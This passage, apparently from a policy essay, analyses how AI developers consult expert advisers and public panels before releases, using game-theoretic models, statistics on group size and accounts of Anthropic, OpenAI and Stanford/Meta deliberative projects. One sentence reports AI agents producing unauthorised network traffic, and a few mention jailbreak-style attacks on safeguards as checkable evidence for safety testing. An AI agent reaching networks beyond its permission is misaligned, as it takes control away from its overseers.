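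The developer learns more when the ranges are narrower. Within a range of length ℓ, its average squared error is ℓ²/12. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark that uses the model to test the honesty of language models as advisers, sets out this formula. With no advice, the error is 1/12, or 0.0833. Averaged over the three ranges, it is 0.0159, so the advice removes about 81 per cent of the developer's uncertainty, measured as variance. The table gives the most informative outcome for several values of b, and its last column shows what the developer would lose if it let the adviser decide.

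| Extra restriction the adviser wants (b) | Messages the adviser can use | Range covered by the gravest warning | Uncertainty removed | Developer's loss if it decides | Developer's loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 96% | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 81% | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 63% | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 to 1 | 27% | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
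| 0.25 | None that inform | 0 to 1 | 0% | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |

A cautious adviser's reassurance is more precise than the same adviser's alarm. At b = 0.05, the mildest message narrows t to about an eighth of the scale, while the gravest narrows it only to a range covering more than half the scale. A developer can therefore learn a lot when a well-known critic finds a model acceptable, and much less when that critic objects again. For an adviser who wants a wider release than the developer does, such as a scientist eager to use the model, warnings are more informative than reassurances.

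The last two columns show a drawback of seeking advice but keeping the decision. An adviser with the power to decide would choose t + b, giving the developer a loss of b². When b is below about 0.29, this is less than the developer loses by deciding for itself on vague advice. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes more generally that a decider who can commit in advance to how it will respond can achieve outcomes that one who stays free to respond as it likes cannot. The example makes delegation look better than it would be in practice, because the adviser knows everything about the model and the developer knows exactly how biased the adviser is. A real adviser would make mistakes, and the developer would have to answer for them.

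Advisers also lose when developers cannot trust them. In this model, the developer's average choice equals the average t whatever the adviser says, so slanted advice does not increase restriction on average and only makes it fit the danger less well. With b = 0.05, the adviser's expected loss is 0.0184, against 0.0025 if the developer could rely on an exact and honest report. Someone who wants dangerous models restricted therefore has reason to want a way to prove what they know.

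At any value of b, the model also allows a worse outcome, which economists call babbling. The developer ignores the adviser, so the adviser has no reason to choose words carefully, and because the advice is careless, the developer is right to ignore it. Advisers who seem not to take their task seriously may have noticed that the developer ignores their advice.

A biased adviser can still answer some questions credibly. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods whose values to a buyer are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The seller only wants to make a sale, so the buyer would learn nothing from being told that both are excellent. But the seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, an adviser who would welcome every possible safeguard could credibly tell a developer which of two safeguards to build first. Wolitzky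 doubts how robust this result is, because the seller has to be completely indifferent between the goods. An adviser who invented one of the safeguards may favor it in the ranking.

### Advisers with a reputation to protect

An adviser who does not answer for a release can still lose standing over it. Economic theory gives some reasons to doubt that this risk can substitute for responsibility, even though an expert who wants to be known for good judgement might be expected to try to judge well.

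*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies experts who want to seem well informed. Its simplest case can be applied to an adviser whose information points the right way 80 per cent of the time and an AI model that everyone considers 90 per cent likely to be safe. If the adviser finds signs of danger, the probability of danger rises from 10 to about 31 per cent by Bayes' rule. The developer would want to know this, but "safe" is still the likelier answer, so an adviser who wants to be proved right will give it. With information this accurate, the adviser reports honestly only if the prior probability of safety is between 20 and 80 per cent. Outside that range, the adviser repeats what people already believe, and the developer learns nothing from the consultation.

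More detailed information is of limited help. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that, except in special cases, experts who care about seeming accurate cannot report everything they know. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what people expect because they fear that an extreme claim will look badly informed. *Professional Advice*, their 2006 companion article, finds that at most two distinct messages get through. Such an expert can indicate the direction of a risk but not its size.

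They assume that the truth comes out whatever the expert said. This is often false of release decisions. If a developer withholds a model because of a warning, nobody learns whether the model would have done harm, so nobody can refute the warning, whereas a mistaken reassurance can end in a public disaster. This gives advisers a reason to err towards caution, which works against the pull towards conformity when most people expect the model to be safe. But an adviser without decision authority is less protected from being proved wrong than a regulator, because the developer may release the model despite the warning.

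For an adviser, seeming impartial is a separate concern from seeming accurate. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models a decider who does not know whether an adviser is "good", sharing the decider's aims, or "bad", always pushing in one direction. In a release decision, the developer may suspect that the adviser would object to any release. Suppose danger and safety are equally likely, the adviser's information is right 80 per cent of the time, and the developer sees a 50 per cent chance that the adviser is biased. In the last round of Morris's model, when no later advice is at stake, a good adviser reports honestly and a biased one always warns. Only a good adviser would give a reassurance, so it lowers the developer's estimate of the probability of danger from 50 to 20 per cent. A warning raises the estimate from 50 to only 60 per cent, whereas a warning from an adviser known to be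 good would raise it to 80.

A good adviser in the earlier round shares the developer's aims and has no vanity, but has to think about the next round. Biased advisers warn more often, so every warning makes the developer more suspicious of the adviser, even a warning that proves correct. A good adviser who sees danger may keep quiet so that the developer will still listen next time. If the later decisions matter enough, the earlier advice conveys nothing. The argument applies most directly to a standing advisory council, whose members expect the developer to consult them again on the next model.

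Morris finds that deciders can still benefit from paying attention to reputations, because biased advisers moderate their claims to protect their standing and deciders gradually learn whom to trust. In some cases, either benefit can outweigh the loss of honest warnings. Concern for reputation can also make advisers bolder. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, find circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular side for the sake of their reputations. The effect also depends on whose opinion the adviser cares about. A scientist who fears that colleagues will suspect them of selling out to a company has a reason to exaggerate criticism of that company, whatever the company thinks of it.

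### How people behave when they advise

Experiments can test whether advisers are in fact careless. In *Contingent Weighting in Self-Other Decision Making*, Laura Kray (2000) compared people choosing for themselves with people choosing for others or advising them. Those acting for others gave more weight to the most important attribute, while people choosing for themselves weighed the attributes more evenly. *Advice versus Choice*, by Jason Dana and Daylian Cain (2015), reviews research on such differences.

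If this carries over to AI, an outsider would concentrate on the gravest danger of a release and neglect lesser matters, such as how much a safeguard inconveniences ordinary users. The resulting advice would resemble the excessive caution described in the objection, but it could come from an adviser who is neither lazy nor indifferent. This narrow focus may even be useful to a company whose staff have spent months on the lesser matters. The experiments involved much smaller choices than whether to release a frontier model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

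Making people answer for their judgements helps less reliably than the objection assumes. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a research review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, covers many experiments in which subjects expected to have to justify themselves to someone. The expectation made them think more carefully and self-critically mainly when they learned of it before making up their minds, and when the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy, was interested in how they had reached their view and had not revealed its own. Subjects who knew what the audience believed tended to move towards that belief, and those who had already committed themselves tended to defend what they had said.

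An adviser who has to explain a recommendation to a developer's executives in launch week knows what they would like to hear. Full responsibility for the release does not give the executives the conditions for careful thought either, because they report to investors and know what those investors would like to hear.

### The developer does not bear all the harm

The objection rests on a comparison between advisers and a developer that bears the full consequences of its decisions, but no developer does. In an invented example, a release earns the developer 10 if all goes well and causes damage of 200 if the model has a serious flaw, of which the developer pays 40 through fines, lawsuits and lost customers. The developer then gains on average from releasing the model whenever the chance of a flaw is below 20 per cent. When everyone else's losses are counted too, the release is worthwhile only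 if that chance is below about 5 per cent. Benefits to users beyond what they pay would raise that figure somewhat.

An adviser who objects at any risk is wrong when the chance of a flaw is 2 per cent, but at 10 per cent the adviser is right and the developer is wrong. The b in Crawford and Sobel's model therefore measures how far the adviser disagrees with the developer, not which of them is closer to the public interest. With frontier models, the harm to the public may be much larger than the developer's own loss. The harms that OpenAI classes as severe would far exceed the maximum fine for a violation under the Californian act. Courts could also award damages, but a company could not pay more than it has.

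Advisers who have a stake in the outcome but no responsibility for it, such as the maintainers of widely used software, have good reason to read a new model's test results closely. But their stake also biases their advice toward delay, because they suffer if the developer releases the model too early and gain little if the model earns money or helps people in other fields.

Advisers' independence from the company's revenue is valuable in itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues want decisions to be challenged by people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through. They cite NASA, the American space agency, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could kill astronauts. Their counter-example is the Boeing 737 MAX, where the regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people.

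Insiders are not always silent, though. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he has publicly put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and he still works there. They also report that engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026, but the company did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. This delay occurred even though the engineers had full access and the company had a motive to pay attention because it was answerable for the result.

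### Evidence that speaks for itself

The results of Crawford and Sobel's model depend on the developer being unable to check what advisers tell it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with a line of theory, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Bias does much less damage under that assumption.

An adviser who wants as much restriction as possible, and who can prove any danger that exists, will show the proof if the danger is as grave as it could be. A developer that receives no proof can therefore rule out the gravest danger. An adviser with evidence of the next gravest danger then has a reason to show it too, because silence would make the developer underestimate the risk. The same reasoning applies to each lesser danger until silence means that there is nothing to report, so the developer ends up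 fully informed even though the adviser doesn't share its aims.

A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of its mathematical manuscripts. Any mathematician could check the sign, so it made no difference whether the person who found the error was responsible for anything, wanted applause or disliked the company. For a model, the equivalent would be a set of instructions that gets round its safeguards every time, or a working attack on a copy of a real system, because the developer can run these itself.

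Not all advice can take this form. An adviser can prove that a safeguard fails by producing a working attack, but can't prove that it holds with any single demonstration. An adviser's failure to report an attack is evidence that the safeguard holds only if the developer knows that the adviser looked for one and had enough access to find it. A psychiatrist may have good reason to think that a chatbot would make lonely people lonelier, but be unable to prove it before the launch. And nobody can prove that mathematicians ought to welcome machine-made proofs. On questions like these, the developer still has to decide how far to trust the adviser.

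This kind of trust can be reasonable, because most professionals dislike lying and some could lose a licence for it. Wolitzky reports that even a very small disincentive to lie can help to explain why two parties settle on the most informative way of communicating instead of exchanging messages that carry no information, provided that a graver message always means a graver risk. An adviser's conscience may therefore matter more than their formal liability, though it can't remove a sincere disagreement about how cautious to be.

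### Consultation as cover

A developer can also misuse advisers who carry no responsibility for the outcome by letting them take the blame for a decision it has already made.

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested how blame shifts when someone delegates a decision. One player could choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or delegate the choice to another player, and the players who received the money could then punish the others. When the second player chose the unfair division, the recipients punished mainly that player and largely spared the one who had delegated the choice. People were also more willing to delegate when punishment was possible.

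The experiment only partly matches outside advice. Its second player made the choice, which an adviser cannot do, so an attentive public should still blame the developer. But the public is not always attentive, as the misreporting of AGMAI's role showed. If the release of a dangerous model came with similar confusion about the advisers' role, a developer might reasonably expect its list of eminent consultants to soften the reaction, and take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. Consultation would then have made the release worse, even if all the advice was sound.

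Rosenbacke and colleagues connect this to a theory of institutions in which organisations adopt committees and procedures that make them look legitimate while their work goes on as before. One sign of this, they say, is that a company records an objection only after it has decided, since such a record shows that somebody heard the objection but not that it could have changed the decision. They propose writing down, before the company acts, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. If the company overrode a warning, the record then identifies who did so, and that person can be blamed rather than the adviser.

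Advisers can protect themselves to some extent by publishing their advice in their own words before the developer acts, as AGMAI did. Publication may also make the advice more informative. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl model several advisers who each hold a different piece of the relevant information. These advisers convey nothing to a single listener but can convey everything when there are several. Feddersen and Gradwohl apply this result to how open advisory committees should be. A public recommendation reaches regulators and rival companies as well as the developer that asked for it. However, a result from one model is weak evidence for opening every meeting.

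Advisers can also resign in protest. In the terms of the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, resignation is a signal rather than cheap talk, because the person resigning gives something up. An employee gives up a salary, but an unpaid adviser gives up only the advisory role, so the developer learns less from the adviser's resignation.

### Pay, signed reasons and published forecasts

A developer could try to make its advisers more accountable without giving them a vote. The most direct way, making them liable for harm, would probably backfire. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that judging decisions by their outcomes can lead a surgeon to keep their death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Similarly, an adviser who could be sued over a release but never over a delay would have a financial reason to advise against release.

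Paying advisers addresses carelessness by giving them time to read the test results properly. But an adviser who hopes that the developer will renew a contract has a reason to be agreeable, and so do outside assessors that work under contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which took millions from the energy company Enron, signed its accounts and collapsed along with it. They propose that all participating laboratories pay into a common fund that an independent body manages, so that no laboratory pays its own checkers. Nine unpaid mathematicians don't need such a fund to stay independent, but they have other jobs, and a developer cannot expect them to spend three months on each model.

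Asking advisers for signed, written reasons is easier. An adviser who has to write down why a safeguard is inadequate must at least think of a reason, and other experts can examine it. Lerner and Tetlock's findings suggest telling advisers about this requirement at the start and asking them to explain how they reached their conclusions. The signature is less clearly useful than the reasons. It ties the adviser's reputation to the advice, which encourages the conformity that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe and the self-censorship that Morris describes. The record that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would keep the names of challengers from the public, so that junior people can object without repercussions. A developer could do the same for outsiders by publishing a council's arguments without saying which member made which. The developer would lose some of the prestige of the members' names,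 so its willingness to do this would indicate whether it wanted them for their advice or their prestige.

Published forecasts come closest to holding advisers to account for accuracy. The adviser gives a probability for an event that somebody can later check, rather than calling a model unsafe. The penalty can be the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An adviser who believes the chance is 30 per cent expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so, and 0.30 for saying either 0 or 60 per cent. Advisers therefore minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe, and the developer learns how likely they think the event is, which a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would not show.

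The rule works only on advisers who care about the penalty. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that experts who know how good they are, and want others to know it too, may exaggerate their probabilities, because better-informed people tend to hold more extreme beliefs. It is also hard to judge who forecasts well when disasters are rare. If one adviser puts the chance of serious harm at 5 per cent per release and another at 1 per cent, the first would give ten releases in a row without harm a probability of 60 per cent and the second 90 per cent. Ten harmless releases would therefore be only weak evidence for the second adviser's forecast, and by then the models would be long out of date.

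Forecasts are more useful on smaller questions that will be answered soon, whether or not the developer releases the model. Before OpenAI tested Astra against attempts to get round its restrictions, an adviser could have forecast what share of the harmful requests Astra would refuse, then compared the forecast with OpenAI's result. A developer that releases a model in stages can also ask advisers to forecast how many serious incidents the first group of users will report, and check the forecasts before it admits the next group.

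## How many people to consult

AGMAI had nine members, and more than 600 people answered its public form. The better size for a consultation depends on whether the developer wants an accurate estimate, a search for flaws or a measure of public opinion. If the developer shares secrets with its advisers, each additional adviser is another person who might leak them.

The table compares nine people with 600. Its inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for releases of AI models.

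| Purpose or risk | Assumption | 9 people | 600 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fact | Advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.3 | Worth 2.6 independent advisers | Worth 3.3 |
| Having at least one person notice a flaw | Each has a 1% chance of noticing it | 9% | 99.8% |
| Having at least one person leak a secret | Each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it | 4% | 95% |
| Measuring opinion | Random sample, opinion evenly divided | Within 33 percentage points | Within 4 percentage points |

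The last row gives the usual 95 per cent margin of error, which is only a rough guide for a group as small as nine.

### Estimating a fact

Suppose a developer asks several advisers to estimate how often people will get round a safeguard in the first month after a release. Every estimate will be somewhat wrong. Averaging the estimates tends to cancel out the part of the error that is particular to each adviser. It doesn't reduce the part that all the advisers share, which may arise because they have read the same test report.

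In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler calculated how many independent advisers a group with correlated errors is worth. If each adviser's error has variance σ² and any two advisers' errors have correlation r, the average of n estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r), so the group is worth m independent advisers. However large n becomes, m stays below 1/r, which is 3.33 when r is 0.3.

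If one adviser's typical error is 10 percentage points and advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of nine estimates has a typical error of 6.1 points and the average of 600 has one of 5.5. With independent errors, the figures would be 3.3 and 0.4. The developer would gain more from advisers who make different mistakes than from a larger number who make similar mistakes. Five advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are together as accurate as 3.6 independent advisers, and more accurate than any number of advisers with a correlation of 0.3. For example, one of the five might have personally attacked the safeguard, and another might have spent years moderating users of an earlier product.

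Research on averaging also favours small groups, if the members are well chosen. In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick analysed 90 existing sets of estimates. They ranked the judges by a sign of ability, such as recent accuracy, and averaged the estimates of the top five. This worked well in a wide range of conditions, while averaging everyone's estimates and relying on a single judge each did badly in some. A developer can use this method only if it knows which advisers have been right before, which is another reason to ask them for checkable forecasts.

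Discussion can make people's errors more alike. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see others' answers before revising their own. Those students' answers converged without becoming more accurate as a group, and the students grew more confident. A developer should therefore collect its advisers' estimates in writing before they meet.

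People can also waste the estimates they receive. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Ilan Yaniv and Maxim Milyavsky (2007) gave participants two, four or eight estimates by others. The participants tended to discount the estimates furthest from their own first guess. An executive who expects a launch to go well may likewise discount the one adviser who disagrees.

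### Voting, and the temptation not to read

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows when larger groups make better decisions. A group chooses between two answers, one of which is right, by majority vote. Each member independently picks the right answer with the same probability p. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward one if p is above one half and falls toward zero if p is below one half.

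If each person independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority in a group of nine is right 73 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 601 almost always. If each person's chance is 52 per cent, the figures are 55 and 84 per cent. But if it is 48 per cent, the group of nine is right 45 per cent of the time and the group of 601 only 16 per cent. So when most people hold a mistaken belief about a technical matter, consulting more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

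The theorem also requires a question with a right answer, such as whether a safeguard will stop 95 per cent of attacks. Whether a chatbot should write erotica is largely a matter of what people value. Independence among voters is even harder to achieve. If every voter relies on the developer's test report, and the report has a one in ten chance of misleading them all, the majority will be wrong roughly a tenth of the time or more, however many people vote.

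A developer also cannot assume that advisers will vote for what their own information suggests. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that even people who all want the right answer may have reason to vote against their own information. A vote changes the result only when the others are tied, and a tie is evidence about what the others know.

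Members of a large group also have less reason to inform themselves. If everyone else is equally likely to vote either way, a member of a group of nine casts the deciding vote 27 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent in a group of 601. Someone who would need two days to read the test results therefore has about eight times as much reason to read them in the smaller group. *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem* (Kaushik Mukhopadhaya, 2003) models jurors for whom listening to the evidence takes effort. Each juror hopes that the others will listen, so a larger jury can reach worse verdicts than a smaller one.

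A developer can reduce this free-riding by paying advisers for their time or by making each one responsible for a different part of the material. Dividing the material leaves fewer people looking at each part, so it suits estimates and summaries better than a search for hidden flaws.

### Noticing a flaw and keeping a secret

A vote is a poor way to look for flaws. If each of 600 people has a 1 per cent chance of noticing that a safeguard fails, about six will notice and be outvoted by the other 594. A single clear report is enough if the developer can check it, so what matters is the chance that at least one person notices. If each of n people independently notices with probability q, that chance is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1 per cent, the developer needs to consult about 300 people for a 95 per cent chance of hearing about the flaw.

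A developer that chooses the right people can consult far fewer of them. Nine specialists who each have a 30 per cent chance of noticing a flaw will find it 96 per cent of the time, and matching them would take about 320 people with a 1 per cent chance each. This works when the developer knows which specialists to ask, as it does for a weakness in a cyber safeguard. But if a chatbot misunderstands how people in one region talk about despair, the developer may not know that it needs anyone from that region until somebody there complains. A large, varied group is most useful for problems like this, which a large group of similar people could miss altogether.

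Consulting more people also produces more false alarms. If one in five people sends a mistaken complaint, the developer has to read about 120 mistaken complaints to find six good ones. A group of nine would send about two mistaken complaints and usually no good ones.

The chance of a leak follows the same formula, with q as each person's chance of leaking, so a developer that adds people to catch a flaw also makes a leak more likely. For example, each person might have a 1% chance of catching the flaw and a 0.5% chance of leaking. If a leak does as much harm as catching the flaw does good, and each of these amounts counts as 1, the expected net gain from showing the secret to n people is (1 − 0.99ⁿ) − (1 − 0.995ⁿ). The gain peaks at 0.25 with about 140 people. It is only 0.04 for nine people, who usually miss the flaw, and 0.05 for 600, who almost certainly leak the secret. With these chances,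 if a leak does more than twice as much harm as catching the flaw does good, the developer does best to show the secret to nobody.

The harm from a leak depends on what the advisers have seen. A leaked launch date embarrasses the company, but a criminal could use a method for getting round a model's safeguards.

### Whose opinion a sample represents

When a developer asks people what they want, the views they share are useful information rather than errors. If 80 per cent of users dislike a planned feature, the developer needs to know that. A larger random sample then reduces the margin of error, to 4 percentage points for 600 people and 3 for 1,000.

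The margin of error accounts only for chance in sampling, and a sample of volunteers can be wrong by far more. Suppose 40 per cent of a profession supports a proposal, and 30 per cent of the supporters and 10 per cent of everyone else answer a survey about it. Two thirds of the replies will then be favourable, whether 600 people answer or 6,000. AGMAI's form had this weakness. Organisers of public panels try to avoid it by recruiting people who match the population in age, income and other traits, but this corrects only for the traits they measure.

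A developer must decide which population the people it consults should match. It could choose its users, the citizens of one country, or the people most exposed to a particular harm. A random sample of 1,000 adults may include only a handful of people with a rare illness, so a developer worried about them should ask a group of patients. Even a group of nine, which is too small to represent a country statistically, can include somebody who knows what the harm is like.

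### The constitution that 1,002 Americans wrote

According to The Living Library's *Big tech driven deliberative projects*, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy, in which ordinary people weigh up a public question. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project recruited 1,002 adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not match it by race because the survey company did not provide that information. They also excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, after pilots without this filter produced poor data.

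The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which made it harder to take part without reading. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and statements they could not use, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.

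The researchers chose statements by their support in each of two groups, not just by their total votes. Software sorted the participants into the groups by how they had voted, then multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other scored 0.72, just under the eventual cut-off of 0.723. If everyone in a group of 700 supported a statement but only 10 per cent of a group of 300 did, it would win 73 per cent of the vote but score only 0.10.

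This protects a minority that is large enough, and votes differently enough, for the software to treat it as a group. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is accurate for smaller minorities. A statement could score 0.96 even if the 2 per cent of each group who rejected it were the people it would hurt.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, the written principles that guide training. One used the public's version and the other used Anthropic's. The two versions shared about half of their ideas, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well in language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. It matched Americans' political opinions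 slightly less well, by 2 or 3 percentage points for every political group. The researchers think this was because it declined to give an opinion more often, which is roughly what people had asked for when they called for impartiality.

The experiment shows that a developer can turn the views of 1,000 people into a working model without making it less capable. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between them. According to the 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic later used one principle from this work in its products, that the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

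### OpenAI's survey of 1,000 people in 19 countries

OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), which announced a new version, mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people as preparation for much broader public input. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported results from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

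Without reading the Model Spec, each participant reviewed five to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and on average participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

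OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes and reviewed them internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, the company adopted a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad audience on any topic. There was also substantial support among participants for political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused this because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more research. In both cases participants were more permissive than the company, so a public panel may ask a developer to loosen restrictions as well as tighten them.

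OpenAI had a fair reason to overrule its participants on political targeting, because people who judge one response at a time are not prompted to consider the effects of a model writing a million of them. But OpenAI chose to design the study that way. It acknowledges that participants did not weigh one principle against another, and that it did not check its final proposals with them.

The number of participants also overstates how many people considered any one question. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that OpenAI built from the same survey, averages about 17 participants per request. If 1 per cent of people would notice a problem, the chance that at least one of 17 participants notices it is about 16 per cent. Participants could write their own criteria for a good response, but nobody else saw or rated them. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four highly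 rated criteria per request, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. A developer looking for overlooked harms would do better to read the full version.

Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original survey. When one response met the criteria better than another, an individual preferred it a little over 60 per cent of the time. The criteria agreed with the crowd's average ranking more often, on about 75 per cent of pairs of responses, as one would expect when people disagree.

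### Stanford's forums with Meta and other companies

Participants in the Anthropic and OpenAI studies gave their answers separately. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab also has participants talk to one another. It recruits a representative sample, gives people balanced briefing materials, and lets them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. Siu, the lab's associate director, reports in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that two such forums held with Meta included 1,500 people from six countries.

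At the first Community Forum, Democracy Technologies reports, participants spent one online session on how chatbots should offer advice and another on how chatbots should interact with people. The second, in October 2024, covered how AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, should provide proactive and personalised experiences, according to *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

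The latest results come from an industry-wide forum in November 2025, in which Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that the 503 participants from the United States and India favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of agents in medicine and finance, but became more open to such uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. If half the sample lived in each country, the margin of error for each would be about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough for preferences this broad.

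Neither Stanford nor Meta names a product that any of the six companies changed as a result. Stanford promised a second industry-wide forum for 2026, but the lab's invitation to a July 2026 symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, lists only the 2025 forum.

All these panels dealt mostly with how a model should behave in use, and none advised on whether a particular model was ready for release. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates model behavior from the dangers of frontier capabilities and the safeguards they require, which the company handles under its *Preparedness Framework*. The participants who wanted agents to ask for approval came closest to advising on release, because a developer could make that safeguard a condition of launching an agent. OpenAI's participants were also, in effect, commenting on the release of a feature when they discussed erotica.

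### Whether the panels are for show

Critics of such exercises use the term "participation washing" when a company consults people to look responsible or to extract free ideas. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on city planning, ranked forms of participation on an eight-rung ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She regarded consultation as token participation when nothing guaranteed that officials would act on what they heard.

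The best early evidence on AI companies fits the criticism. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 people, nine of whom worked at companies developing AI, between September 2022 and January 2023. The interviewees thought participation was worthwhile but expensive. It happened in scattered projects, and companies had no incentive to be open about it. Some interviewees worried about exploiting the participants. The researchers concluded that participants received no power over decisions and that the projects had little lasting effect on the companies. They had found several interviewees through their own contacts, so the study does not show how common each problem was.

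The interviews took place before any of the panels described above. Since then, Anthropic's researchers have published their participants' votes and the code that selected the principles, and OpenAI has published its survey data, so at least these two companies have become more open. A problem from the interviews that is harder to solve is that the developer of a general-purpose model can't easily tell whose views to seek. Groves and colleagues argue that participation works only when organisers understand the context in which people will use a system, and a general-purpose model has no single context.

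The case against the newer panels is that the companies still choose the questions, interpret the answers and decide what to do. The panels' known effects are one principle at Anthropic and one clarified passage at OpenAI. Companies can also pick out whatever suits them from the answers. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said after the forum of November 2025 that the participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas at Cohere".

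Defenders can reply that a small change to a model's default behaviour affects everyone who uses it. The two companies also published their data, so outsiders can check their interpretation. OpenAI disclosed which popular proposals it had rejected, which a company interested only in publicity could have left out. Siu, who helps run the Stanford forums, writes that such voluntary experiments "aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create incentives for companies to consult the public.

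On balance, the record supports the modest claim that public panels have influenced how two companies word their rules. The criticism that participation is just for show is strongest against the industry-wide forum, although a company may have changed a product without announcing it. A developer could answer this criticism by publicly stating, before a panel meets, which decision is still open and which result would change it, so that people could tell if it ignored that result.

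### A small group with access and an open call without it

A developer can consult both nine people and 600 by showing confidential material only to the small group and inviting anyone to comment on a public description of the planned release. The public commenters see nothing confidential, so the risk of a leak in the illustrative example stays at 4 per cent.

The benefit depends on how much the description reveals. If it exposes half of all flaws, the respondents will almost certainly notice those, and the nine insiders have a 9 per cent chance of catching each of the others. The overall chance of catching a flaw is then about 54 per cent. If a leak again does as much harm as catching the flaw does good, the net gain is 0.50, twice that of the best confidential group of any size. Combining respondents and insiders still does better than the confidential group if the description exposes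 at least about a quarter of the flaws. A vague announcement that a powerful new model is coming would probably expose fewer.

A developer can also consult the public without giving away secrets by using invented examples. OpenAI showed its participants made-up requests and responses, and a developer could do the same to illustrate the behaviour it plans for an unreleased product. Invented examples would not reveal weaknesses that appear only when someone attacks the actual model, so the search for those has to be left to the insiders.

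The public and experts can also answer different questions. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), members of the public state the objectives and experts work out rules of behaviour that would achieve them. Before launching a chatbot for lonely people, a developer could ask a public panel how much inconvenience users would accept in exchange for protection from dependence, then ask clinicians which safeguards would provide that protection. The clinicians would then know what the public wants, without the public having to judge clinical evidence.

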